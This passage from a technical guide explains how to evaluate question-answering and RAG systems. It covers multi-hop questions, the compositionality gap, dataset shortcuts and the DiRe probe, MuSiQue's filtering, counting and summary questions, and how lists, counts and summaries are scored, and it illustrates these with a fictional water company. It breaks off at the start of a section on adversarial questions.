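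Scores on contracts were also low. *KG-QAGen* (2025) asked simple questions about loan agreements, such as what position a named person held, and the best of 13 models scored 0.67 for word overlap with the reference answer. The scoring method may explain part of the shortfall, because an answer of "Bank of America" loses marks if the reference is "Bank of America, N.A."

### What a lookup score supports

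If a test controls for memory, a high score is evidence that a system can find and read a single stated fact in documents like those in the test. It doesn't show that the system can do this in a collection a hundred times larger or for users who phrase their questions differently, or that the model can combine facts or abstain. In *PRGB Benchmark*, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.9% on lookups but 76.1% on questions that needed reasoning.

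A low single-hop score needs investigating before anyone interprets the scores in other categories, because most of them also depend on lookup. If a system finds and reads each fact correctly 80% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will have both facts for a two-hop question only 64% of the time. A score of 60% on two-hop questions would then provide little evidence about its reasoning.

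The first check is to rerun the failed lookups with only the gold evidence, which separates misreading from problems with the search or a long prompt. If they still fail, someone should check the answers for scoring errors before attributing the failures to the model. Tan and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 models often shortened a full date to the month and year, which a strict comparison marks wrong.

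Poor search can raise the score on unanswerable questions, because a model should abstain when it receives nothing useful. In Sun's test, GPT-5.4 with vector search handled all 20 unanswerable questions correctly, even though the search found only 46% of the gold documents overall.

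## Multi-hop questions

To answer a multi-hop question as intended, a model must find information in two or more passages and combine it, so a wrong answer has more possible causes than on a single-hop question. A right answer doesn't necessarily show that the model combined the information, because models can answer many published multi-hop questions without doing so.

### Parallel and sequential retrieval

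Brehme and Jatowt divide multi-hop questions by the searches they require. In parallel retrieval, the question names everything the system has to look up. "By how many points did leakage fall between 2024 and 2025?" names leakage and both years, so one search can return both annual reports. In sequential retrieval, the system must first find a bridge entity, which is a person, place or thing that the question describes but does not name. In the depot question, the bridge entity is Tom Vale, and the system needs his name to search for the staff notice.

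A single search often fails on sequential questions because it ranks passages by how closely they resemble the question, and the last passage in the chain may resemble it very little. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* gives the example of a HotpotQA question that asks for the former name of the animal that a certain nature reserve protects. One article says that the reserve protects bonobos, and another says that the bonobo used to be called the pygmy chimpanzee. A keyword search missed the second article because the question doesn't mention bonobos.

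Retrieving more paragraphs barely helped. On HotpotQA as a whole, the model's F1, a word-overlap score from 0 to 100, was 38.4 with ten retrieved paragraphs and 39.1 with 500. Adding the gold paragraphs to the 500 raised it to 53.1.

A system that can search repeatedly avoids this problem. *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) describes an agent that splits a question into sub-questions, answers the first, and uses that answer in its next search. If a later step fails, the agent keeps the hops it has verified and replans the rest. It also rejects a bridge entity offered as the final answer, so it would not reply "Tom Vale" when asked for a depot. On the MuSiQue dataset, however, it reads the number of hops from each question's identifier, which real users would not supply.

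Some questions labelled sequential do not need a second search. In Brehme and Jatowt's tests, the search found about 79% of the gold evidence for sequential questions and 80% for parallel ("intersection") questions. The two rates are probably close because TRIAD selects similar passages. A tester can check for such questions by running one search per question and counting how often it returns the last passage in the sequence.

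### How errors compound

Suppose a system completes each hop with probability p, and success on one hop does not affect the others. It then completes k hops with probability p^k:

| Success per hop | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 51% | 41% |
| 90% | 81% | 73% | 66% |
| 95% | 90% | 86% | 81% |
| 99% | 98% | 97% | 96% |

A system that finds the right fact on 90% of hops will fail about a third of four-hop questions even if it combines facts perfectly. Better lookup therefore helps most on long chains. Raising the success rate per hop from 90% to 95% raises accuracy on four-hop questions from about 66% to 81%.

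*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) uses this formula but calls independence a simplification. In practice, errors tend to cluster. For example, if one report in ten is badly scanned and each question draws all its facts from a single report, the system can answer 90% of the questions no matter how many hops they have. Hops also differ in difficulty, because the question gives fewer search terms for the later ones. And an agent may recover from an early error by noticing that a search has led nowhere and trying again.

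Two models in the MuSiQue experiments behaved very differently as chains grew. One answered the sub-questions one at a time and had an F1 of 57.9 on two-hop questions, 47.9 on three-hop and 28.1 on four-hop. If F1 is treated as a success rate, the two-hop score implies 76% per hop, which predicts 44 for three hops and 34 for four, so the formula is roughly right for this model.

The other model read all the paragraphs at once and scored about 42 regardless of the number of hops. It may not have been following the chains, since a model that jumps straight to the last fact has the same chance of success however many facts come before it.

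### The compositionality gap

A model may answer every sub-question correctly and still fail the combined question. The compositionality gap measures how often this happens:

gap = (sub-questions all right, combined question wrong) / (sub-questions all right).

Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024), in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, asked Llama 2 13B 1,000 HotpotQA questions along with their sub-questions. The last row of this table follows by subtraction:

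| Sub-questions | Combined question | Share | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | Right | 41.4% | The model combined the facts, or used a shortcut |
| Both right | Wrong | 25.0% | It failed to combine them |
| At least one wrong | Right | 10.7% | Shortcut, memory or luck |
| At least one wrong | Wrong | 22.9% | It missed or misread a fact |

The gap is 25.0 / 66.4, or 38%. An ordinary test would have measured only the model's 52% accuracy on the combined questions.

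Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured the gap on newer models, using closed-book tasks such as giving the birth year of a book's author, or adding 100 to a number and doubling the result. The gap was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, a reasoning model of the same generation. For DeepSeek's models, it was 41% without reasoning and 31% with it. Among Llama 3 models, the gap fell from 72% for the smallest to 39% for the largest, but did not improve between 70 billion and 405 billion parameters.

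The reasoning models could write up to 2,000 tokens before answering, while the prompts led the others to answer immediately. The comparison therefore partly measures how well a model combines facts without writing down the bridge entity. A document-based test that allows written reasoning may produce a smaller gap.

Small models still often fail to combine facts they can recall individually. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 20 two-hop chains. The models recalled almost every individual fact but answered only 11 or 12 of the combined questions correctly in their first phrasing. When they failed, they typically gave the bridge entity, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

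*Composition Collapse* (2026) objects that a model may answer a sub-question correctly once without being able to do so reliably. Suppose a model combines facts perfectly but finds each of two facts on only 80% of attempts, at random. After answering both sub-questions correctly, it must find both facts again to answer the combined question, which it will do 64% of the time. The measured gap would be 36%, entirely because the model sometimes fails to find the facts.

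The paper therefore counts a failure only if the model answers consistently when the wording changes and can answer each sub-question alone. It also reports that training a model on chains of a given length closed most of the gap at that length but helped little at neighbouring lengths, so a good two-hop score is weak evidence of performance on three-hop questions.

Testers need the sub-questions to measure the gap. MuSiQue includes them, and *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the format, in which a placeholder stands for an earlier answer. The depot question would become "Who was head of operations in 2025?" and "At which depot is #1 based?" Testers can replace #1 with the reference answer to test the second hop alone, or with the model's own answer to see how errors carry forward.

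In multilingual tests, models can also answer both sub-questions correctly but get the combined answer wrong. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) reports this failure in up to 18% of two-hop questions.

### HotpotQA and its shortcuts

Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) collected 112,779 questions about Wikipedia in *HotpotQA*. They looked for articles whose first paragraph linked to another article, because the linked article often supplies a bridge entity. For example, to answer when Radiohead's singer was born, one must first identify the singer as Thom Yorke, the bridge entity. Crowdworkers saw the two opening paragraphs, wrote a question that needed both, and marked the supporting sentences. For comparison questions, workers received two items from one of 42 lists of similar things.

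In the standard version of the test, a model receives the two paragraphs needed to answer the question and eight distractors that a search ranked as similar to the question. In a harder version, the system must search the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles.

The crowdworkers never saw the distractors, so the distractors were not guaranteed to contain another plausible answer. In the bonobo question, only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a model can find the former name there without reading about the reserve.

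*Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* tested how well such shortcuts work, using a model that read each paragraph separately and so could not connect them. The model's F1 was 67.1, close to the 69.8 of the best system on the leaderboard. When the researchers kept only five words of each question, starting from the question word, the model still scored 52.1. Graduate students could use shortcuts too, scoring 87.4 on bridge questions with all ten paragraphs and 82.1 with one gold paragraph missing.

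The researchers then read 100 bridge questions to find out why. Of these, 27 needed two hops, 35 had weak distractors, 26 contained redundant clues, eight were plain lookups and four had faulty answers. Stronger distractors could fix the 35 questions with weak ones, but not the 26 with redundant clues. One of the 26 asks which American industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures. The company has only one founder, so the question can be answered without the other clues.

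Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, found shortcuts in 26 of the 50 bridge questions they sampled. When they added documents with false answers that fitted the shortcut but not the full question, a standard model's share of exactly correct answers fell from 42.3% to 26.7%. Training on such documents raised it to 37.7%.

That recovery does not prove that the model had learned to connect facts. The single-paragraph model's score also fell from 67.1 to 46.8 on harder distractors, then recovered to 60.1 after retraining, even though it still read only one paragraph at a time.

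### The DiRe probe

A single-paragraph model shows that a dataset has shortcuts, but not how much another model relies on them. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, devised a probe to measure this. "DiRe" is short for "disconnected reasoning", which means reaching an answer without connecting the facts it depends on. For a question with two gold passages, the probe works as follows:

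1. Ask the question with all the passages and score the answer.
2. Remove the first gold passage, ask again, and record the answer and the model's confidence in it.
3. Restore that passage, remove the second one, and ask again.
4. Score whichever of the two new answers the model was more confident in.
5. Take the lower of the scores from steps 1 and 4. Averaged over all the questions, this is the part of the model's score that it could have earned without connecting the facts.

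When a question has more than two gold passages, the tester tries every way of splitting them into two groups and uses the highest-scoring split. A set of n passages has 2^(n−1) − 1 splits, so a question with four gold passages has seven.

The water company's depot question would probably fail this test. Without the 2025 report, the model still has a notice that mentions only one depot, so it can guess "Eastgate". TRIAD's check would miss the problem because it only detects passages that establish the answer on their own, and this notice just makes the answer easy to guess. The company could fix the question by adding notices that place other employees at other depots.

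XLNet, a strong model from 2019, had an F1 of 71.9 on HotpotQA, but according to the probe, only 17.5 of those points came from connecting facts. A much simpler model earned about as many points that way, so most of the apparent progress between the two came from better use of shortcuts. Language models that have not trained specifically on HotpotQA can use shortcuts too. Bhuiya and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B scored 68.7 on original questions and 44.2 on probe questions.

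The probe can be unfair to a model that remembers one of the missing facts, because the model may correctly connect that fact to the passage it still has. Removing questions that the model can answer closed-book does not fully solve this, since the model may know one fact but not the other, so testers should also ask the sub-questions closed-book. If a model does not report its confidence, testers can count a question as open to shortcuts when either answer is right, though this will overstate the problem.

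### How MuSiQue filters out shortcuts

Trivedi and colleagues built MuSiQue from single-hop questions so that they could check each link in a chain before using it:

1. They took questions from five existing datasets, including SQuAD, and paired two when the second question named the answer to the first.
2. They removed that name from the second question. If trained models could still answer it from a set of ten paragraphs, they usually rejected the pair. "At which depot is [blank] based?" would fail if the paragraphs mentioned only one depot. Only 26.5% of the second questions survived.
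3. They asked the first question without any documents and rejected it if the models could answer from memory. About 75% survived.
4. They joined the remaining pairs into chains and branching structures of two to four hops, and crowdworkers rewrote each one as a single question.
5. They gave each question 20 paragraphs. The distractors came from paragraphs that answered other questions in the pool, so a model could not pick out the gold evidence by its style.

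They also made sure that no sub-question, answer or gold paragraph appeared in both the training and test sets. The dataset has 24,814 answerable questions, and a second version adds an unanswerable copy of each.

The filters made shortcuts less effective. A model limited to one paragraph scored 64.8 on HotpotQA and 32.0 on MuSiQue. Without steps 2 and 3, it would have scored 59.2 on a comparable set. Models trained on the DiRe probe, which measures how well models can do with shortcuts, scored 68.8 on HotpotQA and 37.8 on MuSiQue.

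The questions lost some realism. For example, few users would ask when "the people who captured Malakoff" came to the region where Philipsburg is located. The filters also reflect what models could do in 2021, so testers should repeat the closed-book check.

### MultiHop-RAG and the CRUMQs comparison

Tang and Yang built MultiHop-RAG to test systems that search a collection of documents. They gathered 609 news articles published between September and December 2023, after the training cutoffs of some widely used models. A trained classifier picked out sentences stating facts or opinions, and GPT-4 rewrote each as a self-contained claim and labelled it with an entity and a topic. The researchers grouped two to four claims that shared an entity or topic, and GPT-4 wrote a question from each group. GPT-4 then checked every question, and the researchers reviewed a sample. Of the 2,255 answerable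 questions, 1,078 need two pieces of evidence, 779 need three and 398 need four.

Tang and Yang call the shared label a "bridge", but unlike the bridge in HotpotQA, it is usually either named in the question or the answer itself. A system does not have to find it before searching for the next passage, so most of the questions are probably parallel. The inference questions describe one entity in several ways and ask for its name, and one description may be enough. If a question asked which company cut leakage to 15% and employs Tom Vale, either clue could identify the company.

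*Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces CRUMQs, generated questions that the searched collection cannot fully answer. The paper uses the DiRe probe to compare these questions with MultiHop-RAG on four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concludes that by taking shortcuts, models could answer up to 96.7% of MultiHop-RAG's questions but at most 23.6% of CRUMQs.

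These percentages are ratios of F1 scores, not counts of questions. A ratio of 96.7% means a model kept nearly all of its score when it could not connect the evidence. Guessing may explain part of this, since many of MultiHop-RAG's questions have only two plausible answers. The best scores with all the evidence also differed widely, at 84.4 on MultiHop-RAG and 31.9 on CRUMQs. Even so, the result is a good reason not to treat a high MultiHop-RAG score as proof that a model can combine facts.

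### Plausible distractors

The false documents that misled models in 2019 no longer work well. When Bhuiya and colleagues gave them to Llama 2 70B, its F1 score rose slightly, from 53.9 to 54.6. They therefore built distractors that form a complete alternative chain of reasoning, by changing one detail in a sub-question and having GPT-4 write two linked passages that answered the altered version.

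One original question asks who created the 2003 remake of a 1983 driving game by Bally Midway. The gold passages identify the game as *Spy Hunter* and the creator of its remake as Adam Dawes. The false passages describe a 1983 game by Atari and name Jonathan Fields as the creator of its 2003 remake. GPT-4 answered "Jonathan Fields", overlooking that this game's developer was Atari, not Bally Midway. For the depot question, a similar distractor would be an older report naming a different head of operations and a notice placing that person at Northgate.

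The scores with two and four false passages come from different sets of questions, so each has its own baseline:

| Model | F1 before and after two false passages | F1 before and after four |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 66.1 → 53.9 | 72.7 → 51.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 67.9 → 50.1 | 68.7 → 43.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.6 → 56.0 | 78.5 → 43.1 |

GPT-4's score fell 14 points with four false passages. Passages linked into a rival chain lowered most models' scores more than unrelated passages did, which suggests that the chain itself misled the models. GPT-3.5 was a slight exception.

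These models are all old now, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current ones, but the method still works as a test. The false passages need to be checked first, because some may contradict the gold evidence or offer a second correct answer. Bhuiya and colleagues found contradictions in 13 of the 132 examples in one group and discarded those examples.

### Does hop count still predict difficulty?

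Xiang, Han and Ding (2026), in *BRIDGE*, generated 11,857 questions about 262 research papers. Some follow a chain, while others collect several facts in parallel. A language model graded the answers from 0 to 5. ChatGPT-5 did equally well on two-hop questions and longer ones, but its scores varied with the kind of evidence and its location:

| Questions | ChatGPT-5's score |
|---|---|
| Two hops | 4.43 |
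| Three or more hops | 4.42 |
| Evidence mainly in text | 4.63 |
| Evidence mainly in tables | 4.10 |
| All evidence on pages 1–2 | 4.69 |
| Furthest evidence on pages 11–20 | 3.88 |

Gemini 3 also scored almost the same on two-hop questions (4.00) and longer ones (4.02). These results do not fit the compounding formula, possibly because the models had the whole paper and did not have to search for each fact. Partial credit may also hide errors that would make a short answer wrong.

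Search made the task much harder. Gemini's score fell by 1.7 points when a retriever gave it only three pages per question. Systems that had to search gave fewer acceptable responses to Liu and colleagues' questions as the number of hops rose, and Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern in their news questions. Hop count may therefore matter more when a system must first find each fact, but none of these studies isolates that effect because their questions also differ in other ways.

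*When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) studied systems that search in several rounds to answer scientific multi-hop questions. On average, 87.3% of the systems' wrong answers came after they had found the correct entity or claim. The paper attributes these errors to a failure to combine the evidence.

That explanation is probably too broad. If a system retrieved the notice placing Vale at Eastgate but never found the report naming him as head of operations, its error could fall into this category even though it lacked half the evidence. The category also includes vague answers that did not name the required entity. The 87.3% is a share of errors, not of all answers, so it can be high even for a system that rarely fails.

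Reasoning models can also take too many steps. In *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, DeepSeek-R1 made more hops than necessary on 60% of inference questions. Other responses, including some by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had the right number of hops but a partly wrong chain. Counting a model's reasoning steps is therefore a poor way to check whether it followed the intended path.

A label such as "three-hop" needs more detail. Along with the number of hops, testers should record whether the retrieval is parallel or sequential, whether the question passed a shortcut check, and where the evidence is.

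### What a failure says about reasoning

A wrong answer to a multi-hop question is not, by itself, evidence of poor reasoning. Testers can narrow down the cause by checking four things in order:

1. Were all the gold passages in the prompt? If one was missing, the search failed.
2. Can the model answer each sub-question from the same prompt, reliably and in different wordings? If not, it has trouble finding or reading a fact.
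3. Does the combined question succeed with only the gold evidence? If it does, the other passages were probably the problem, and the wrong answer may match one of them.
4. Does the model succeed when told to write down the answer to each sub-question first? If so, it can combine the facts but does not always do so unprompted.

If the model passes the second check but fails the third and fourth, that is good evidence that it cannot combine these facts, provided the question is clear and the scoring is correct. A wrong answer of "Tom Vale" suggests that the model stopped after the first hop, and "Northgate" suggests that it followed the wrong person.

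A model can answer a multi-hop question correctly without visibly working through each hop, so a right answer does not show how the model reached it. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for traces of the bridge entity inside a small Llama 3 model. When the model correctly translated the opposite of a word into Spanish, the English opposite usually appeared first in its internal calculations. When it correctly gave the birth year of a film's director, the director's name usually left no detectable trace. The presence of a trace was only weakly related to accuracy.

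The same model's compositionality gap ranged from 20% to 100% across 18 two-step tasks. A model that fails to combine facts about people and depots may still combine facts about products and manufacturers, so testers need questions about both to find out which it can combine.

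## Comparison, counting and summary questions

A system that follows a chain of facts can stop when it reaches the answer, for example Tom Vale's depot. A synthesis question like "How many pipes burst in 2025?" has no such stopping point, because the evidence may be spread over hundreds of documents and the question doesn't indicate how much there is. A system that has found 12 burst pipes cannot tell from those 12 whether there was a thirteenth. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe this in *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text* as the difference between "find one" and "find all".

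The more items a question requires, the more likely a system is to miss at least one, just as a longer chain of steps is more likely to contain an error. A system that finds each item 95% of the time, independently of the others, will find both figures for a comparison about 90% of the time, but all 20 burst pipes for a count only about 36% of the time. A list of the same pipes would still include 19 of them on average, and a summary that left one out would probably read just as well.

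Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, measured how much harder it is for models to find all matches than to find any one match. They gave models thousands of random strings of letters and asked for a run of five neighbouring strings that met certain conditions. They then asked for all such runs. Only one run qualified, so the right answer stayed the same, but the second question required the model to rule out every other run. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell from 93% to 59%, or from 91% to 20% when it did little reasoning. GPT-5.4's fell only from 95% to 93%. Across the whole test, most failures came from models reaching the limit on output length, so the limit may explain part of the drop.

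### Six kinds of question and their typical errors

| Kind | Example | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two values | Was leakage higher in 2024 or 2025? | Reversed comparison |
| Listing a set | Which depots dealt with a burst pipe in 2025? | Omission |
| Counting or adding | How many pipes burst in 2025? | Double counting |
| Arithmetic on retrieved figures | By what percentage did leakage fall? | Wrong formula, such as 3% (18 − 15) instead of 17% (3/18) |
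| Summarising one document | What did the review of the Mill Lane burst find? | Omission that leaves no visible gap |
| Finding themes in a collection | What do customers complain about most? | Unsupported generalisation |

A model can get a comparison wrong because it missed a fact, even if it correctly compares the numbers it found. *MDBench* (Peper, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one record lists 600 showings for Belgium and another lists 200 for Turkey. A third record adds 500 for Turkey, bringing its total to 700, so a model that overlooks this record will name the wrong country.

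Peper and colleagues had GPT-4o add complications like this to tables and then write one short document per row, so the answer key comes from the table. The best models answered about 81% of the questions correctly, although the documents for each question averaged only 2,400 tokens in total. Faulty questions may account for some of the errors. An annotator checked a number of the questions and judged 87% of those valid, and 700 of the test's 1,000 questions were checked only automatically.

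Questions about sets often combine several conditions. *KG-QAGen*, also known as KG-MuLQA, contains 20,139 questions about 170 loan agreements, generated from a graph of the people, companies, roles and places in each agreement. Some ask which positions two people both hold, and others ask which positions one person holds but another does not. In the second kind, if the model misses that the second person also holds a position, it may wrongly include that position in its answer.

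Gemini 2.0 Flash had the best word-overlap score on the easy questions (0.67), but scored 0.33 on the medium questions and 0.12 on the hard ones. The best score on the hard questions was 0.37, from Llama 3.1 405B. The hard questions also involve more hops and longer answers, so the drop can't be attributed to set operations alone. However, the paper reports that models often replied "Not found" when a question compared sets.

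A model can count an event twice when two documents describe it, such as an engineer's log and a letter to a customer about one burst pipe. If the model also misses another pipe, the errors cancel out and the total is right by luck. Testers should ask for the items as well as the number.

### Why a fixed number of passages is not enough

Most simple RAG systems give the model the same number of passages for every question. If the model receives k passages and the evidence is spread over m, it gets at most k/m of the evidence. For example, if it receives five passages and 20 are relevant, it gets at most 25% of the evidence, even if the search ranks the passages perfectly.

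Questions about themes are especially hard to answer from a few search results. Suppose a water company has 2,000 complaints and the search returns five, four of which mention low pressure. A model may report that low pressure is the main complaint, but the search selected those five for their similarity to the question, so they may not be typical.

Zhu and colleagues tested questions about a whole collection of documents, such as how many datasets a set of research papers uses for a given purpose. They started with 45 papers and added unrelated documents until only about 1% of the collection's 16,294 passages were relevant. With GPT-4o mini, ordinary RAG found 0.8% of the gold evidence. Their own method filters the collection with keywords and can undo a filter that removed too much. It found 21% of the evidence with GPT-4o mini and 49% with Gemini 3 Flash.

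The limit on passages probably doesn't explain all of ordinary RAG's failure, because many of the questions had five or fewer correct items. The search also ranked relevant passages too low. For the question of how many papers apply to the legal domain, for example, it missed a passage whose wording differed too much from the question's.

With GPT-4o mini, ordinary RAG nevertheless counted more accurately than the new method, with an average error of 2.3 compared with 3.2. When most true counts are small, a small guess is rarely far off, so an accurate count is weak evidence that a system found the items.

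Qian and colleagues found that giving the model more passages improved its answers to questions that needed an explanation drawn from many parts of a text, but lowered its scores on factual questions, where most of the extra text was irrelevant.

### Graphs, trees and full text

Some RAG methods prepare for broad questions in advance. In GraphRAG, a language model extracts people, organisations and other entities from the documents and links the related ones in a graph. An algorithm divides the graph into groups of closely linked entities, and the model summarises each group. To answer a broad question, the model drafts a partial answer from each summary and then combines the drafts.

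RAPTOR instead builds a tree by grouping similar passages, summarising each group, and then grouping and summarising the summaries. The search can return a high-level summary for a broad question or an original passage for a narrow one. Both methods work better for questions about themes than for exact counts, because a summary may leave out individual items.

Lithgow-Serrano, Kletz and colleagues, in *Assessing RAG System Capabilities on Financial Documents*, compared these two methods with ordinary vector search and with GFM-RAG, which uses a neural network to search a graph of facts. Their test, FinDoc-RAG, has 632 questions about 46 documents from the bank UBS. GPT-4o mini wrote the answers and also judged whether each one was correct. This table merges the test's nine levels into three groups, weighted by the number of questions:

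| System | Factual extraction (463 questions) | Combining several parts of the text (120) | Synthesis across documents (49) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector search | 71% | 68% | 50% |
| RAPTOR | 74% | 68% | 50% |
| GFM-RAG | 73% | 77% | 30% |
| GraphRAG | 63% | 33% | 20% |

The paper's abstract gives the leading systems' accuracy as 0.91 on factual extraction and 0.44 on multi-document synthesis, but its conclusion gives 0.84 for the leading systems on extraction and an average of 0.31 on complex synthesis. The detailed results support 0.84, which is the highest score at any factual level.

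Every system did worst on synthesis across documents, but with only 49 questions, the margin of error is up to 14 percentage points. One of the three levels in that group has only four questions, and GFM-RAG answered all of them correctly. GraphRAG's low score is weak evidence about how it handles broad questions, because the researchers ran it in "local search" mode, which starts from particular entities and does not combine partial answers from all the summaries.

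In the comparison by Qian and colleagues, GraphRAG did better than ordinary RAG on implicit questions that needed an explanation, scoring 28.7 out of 100 against 18.3. A model that read the full text scored 33.2, close to the memory-based method's 35.0. But on explicit factual questions, the full-text model scored only 12.9, against 57.5 for ordinary RAG. The model was Qwen2.5 7B, which is small and now old, so a current model would probably lose much less from reading the full text.

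### Counting over long inputs

*Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) fills prompts with short texts, such as headlines and reviews, and asks questions about the whole set, such as which topic is the most common. The model has to classify nearly every text to answer. Gemini 3 Pro scored 91 out of 100 on prompts of about 8,000 tokens and 62 on prompts of about 128,000. GPT-5's score fell from 86 to 46.

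The researchers put the correct label next to each text to find out whether the models were misclassifying texts or miscounting them. The scores of the four models tested rose by only 0.8 to 10.9 points, so most of the difficulty lay in picking out the relevant texts and counting them.

Some low scores came from questions the models didn't answer. On prompts of 256,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% of the questions, and Gemini 3 Pro reached its output limit on 45%. Testers should report how many questions a model attempted as well as its accuracy on those.

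Bertsch and colleagues also asked questions about transcripts of a *Dungeons & Dragons* show, such as how many times the players rolled dice. GPT-5 scored 16 to 18 points lower when it searched the transcripts by keyword than when it read them in full.

Agents that can write code do better. In *LongHarness Bench*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 50 of the headline-and-review questions, with prompts of about 128,000 tokens, to GPT-5.6 Sol. The model scored 64% by reading the text directly and 86% by using files and scripts, which cost about a third as much. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports a similar gap for GPT-5 on prompts averaging 629,000 tokens: 59% for direct reading and 72% for a coding agent.

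Code seems to help most when a model can turn the documents into a table. In one of Pham and colleagues' tasks, 15 of 700 memos contradict facts established by the others. GPT-5.6 Sol identified exactly those 15 in 44% of trials by reading, and in every trial when it collected the facts in a table and checked them with a script.

In another task, the model had to find the five people out of 160 who met several conditions. It found exactly the right five in 58% of trials by reading, 42% with the same scripting agent and 32% with embedding-based search. Scripts may have helped less here because the conditions needed interpretation. For example, liking watermelon was evidence that someone ate fruit, but owning a watermelon-scented candle was not.

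### Scoring lists and counts

Scorers usually compare a list with a reference list using two measures:

- Precision is the number of correct items in the answer divided by all the items in the answer.
- Recall is the number of correct items in the answer divided by all the items in the reference list.

If eight depots dealt with a burst pipe and a model names five, four of them correctly, its precision (P) is 80% and its recall (R) is 50%. The F1 score combines the two as 2PR/(P + R), which gives 62%. An exact-match score would be zero, which is appropriate when a partial list is useless, as when the company has to warn every household with contaminated water.

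*A Benchmark for Deep Information Synthesis* (Paul, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) applies precision and recall to pairs, such as a country and its growth rate, and counts a pair as correct only if both parts are. The best system tested, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, had a precision of 7.7% and a recall of 10.7%. The 120 tasks require agents to find their own sources on the web, so these scores do not isolate the ability to combine facts.

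Counts need a rule for near misses. Bertsch and colleagues give a score of 0.75^d to an answer that is off by d. Zhu and colleagues divide the error by the true count. The two rules can disagree about which answer is worse:

| True count | Answer | Score under 0.75^d (higher is better) | Error divided by true count (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 50% |
| 100 | 95 | 0.24 | 5% |

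The first rule suits small counts, where each item matters, and the second suits estimates of large totals. Under the second rule, a system that always answers zero has an error of 100%. GPT-4o mini without documents had an average error of 177% on the questions about research papers, which is worse than answering zero every time.

### Scoring a summary

A summary can be worded in many ways, so testers usually list the facts it has to contain. Suppose the water company's review of a burst pipe has ten required facts:

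1. The burst happened on 3 March.
2. It was at Mill Lane.
3. It cut off 4,200 homes.
4. Supply returned after 19 hours.
5. Corrosion caused the burst.
6. The pipe dated from 1962.
7. An inspection in 2023 had found the corrosion.
8. The company had postponed the repair.
9. The company failed to deliver bottled water to 310 customers who needed it.
10. It will replace the pipe by 2027.

A model writes: "On 3 March, a corroded pipe at Mill Lane burst, cutting off 4,200 homes. The pipe dated from 1962, and the company will replace it by 2027. Engineers worked through the night, and customers praised their response."

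The summary reads well, but it covers only six of the ten facts (1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 10). The four it omits matter most to anyone judging the company's conduct. The review also does not support the two claims in the summary's last sentence.

| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of required facts | 6/10 | 60% |
| Precision (supported claims) | 6/8 | 75% |
| F1 | 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) | 67% |
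| Recall, with facts 7, 8 and 9 counted twice | 6/13 | 46% |

Recall alone would give the same 60% to a summary with no invented claims, so testers should report both measures. They should also check each claim against the document, not just the list of required facts. If the review mentioned that the pipe was cast iron, a summary that included this detail would be accurate, even though the detail is not on the list.

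Qian and colleagues score explanations by averaging the share of reference sentences that the answer supports and the share of answer sentences that match the reference. They call this S-F1, but a simple average gives very short answers higher scores than F1 would. A summary that stated one of ten required facts and nothing else would have 100% precision and 10% recall, so its average would be 55% and its F1 would be 18%.

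Questions about themes rarely come with a ready-made list of facts the answer must include. For a set of complaints, testers can create one by labelling each complaint by topic and counting the labels. They can then check whether the model names the most common topics and puts them in the right order.

Whether synthesis looks difficult can depend on the measure. Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues graded the same answers in two ways. At the two hardest levels, the judge marked 44% and 48% of RAPTOR's answers correct. The same answers scored 0.85 out of 1 on a graded measure of similarity in meaning, slightly above RAPTOR's 0.84 on lookups from long reports. Checking the answers against a list of required facts would show whether they were largely complete or merely on the right topic.

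## Unanswerable, false-premise and other adversarial questions

The question types covered so far mostly assume that the documents contain the answer. Users cannot know whether they do before asking, and some questions rest on a false premise. If a model answers when the documents don't support an answer, its made-up answer may look just like a supported one.

### Five meanings of "adversarial"

Testers write adversarial questions to draw out wrong answers, but papers use the word for at least five constructions, which call for different responses:

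| Construction | Water company example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| No answer in the documents | What was leakage in 2023? | Say that the documents do not give it |
| Part of the evidence missing | By how much did leakage change between 2023 and 2025? | Give the 2025 figure, 15%, and say that the 2023 figure is missing |
| False premise | By how many points did leakage rise in 2025? | Correct the premise: it fell by 3 points |
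| Distracting passage | What was leakage in 2025? (The prompt also contains another company's report.) | 15% |
| Conflict with memory | What was leakage in 2025? (The model remembers a different figure from its training.) | 15%, the documents' figure |

LoCoMo's adversarial questions are unanswerable. *IRB* (Do, Taleka and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for false premises, failed searches and conflicts with memory. An average score over such a mixture is hard to interpret, because a model that declined every question would be right on the unanswerable ones and wrong on those where a distracting passage was the only difficulty.

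The response in the last row assumes that the model may use only the documents. If the prompt also lets the model use its memory, the model should mention that the two figures disagree. When two documents contradict each other, the model should report both figures unless one document clearly replaces the other.

### From planted sentences to SQuAD 2.0

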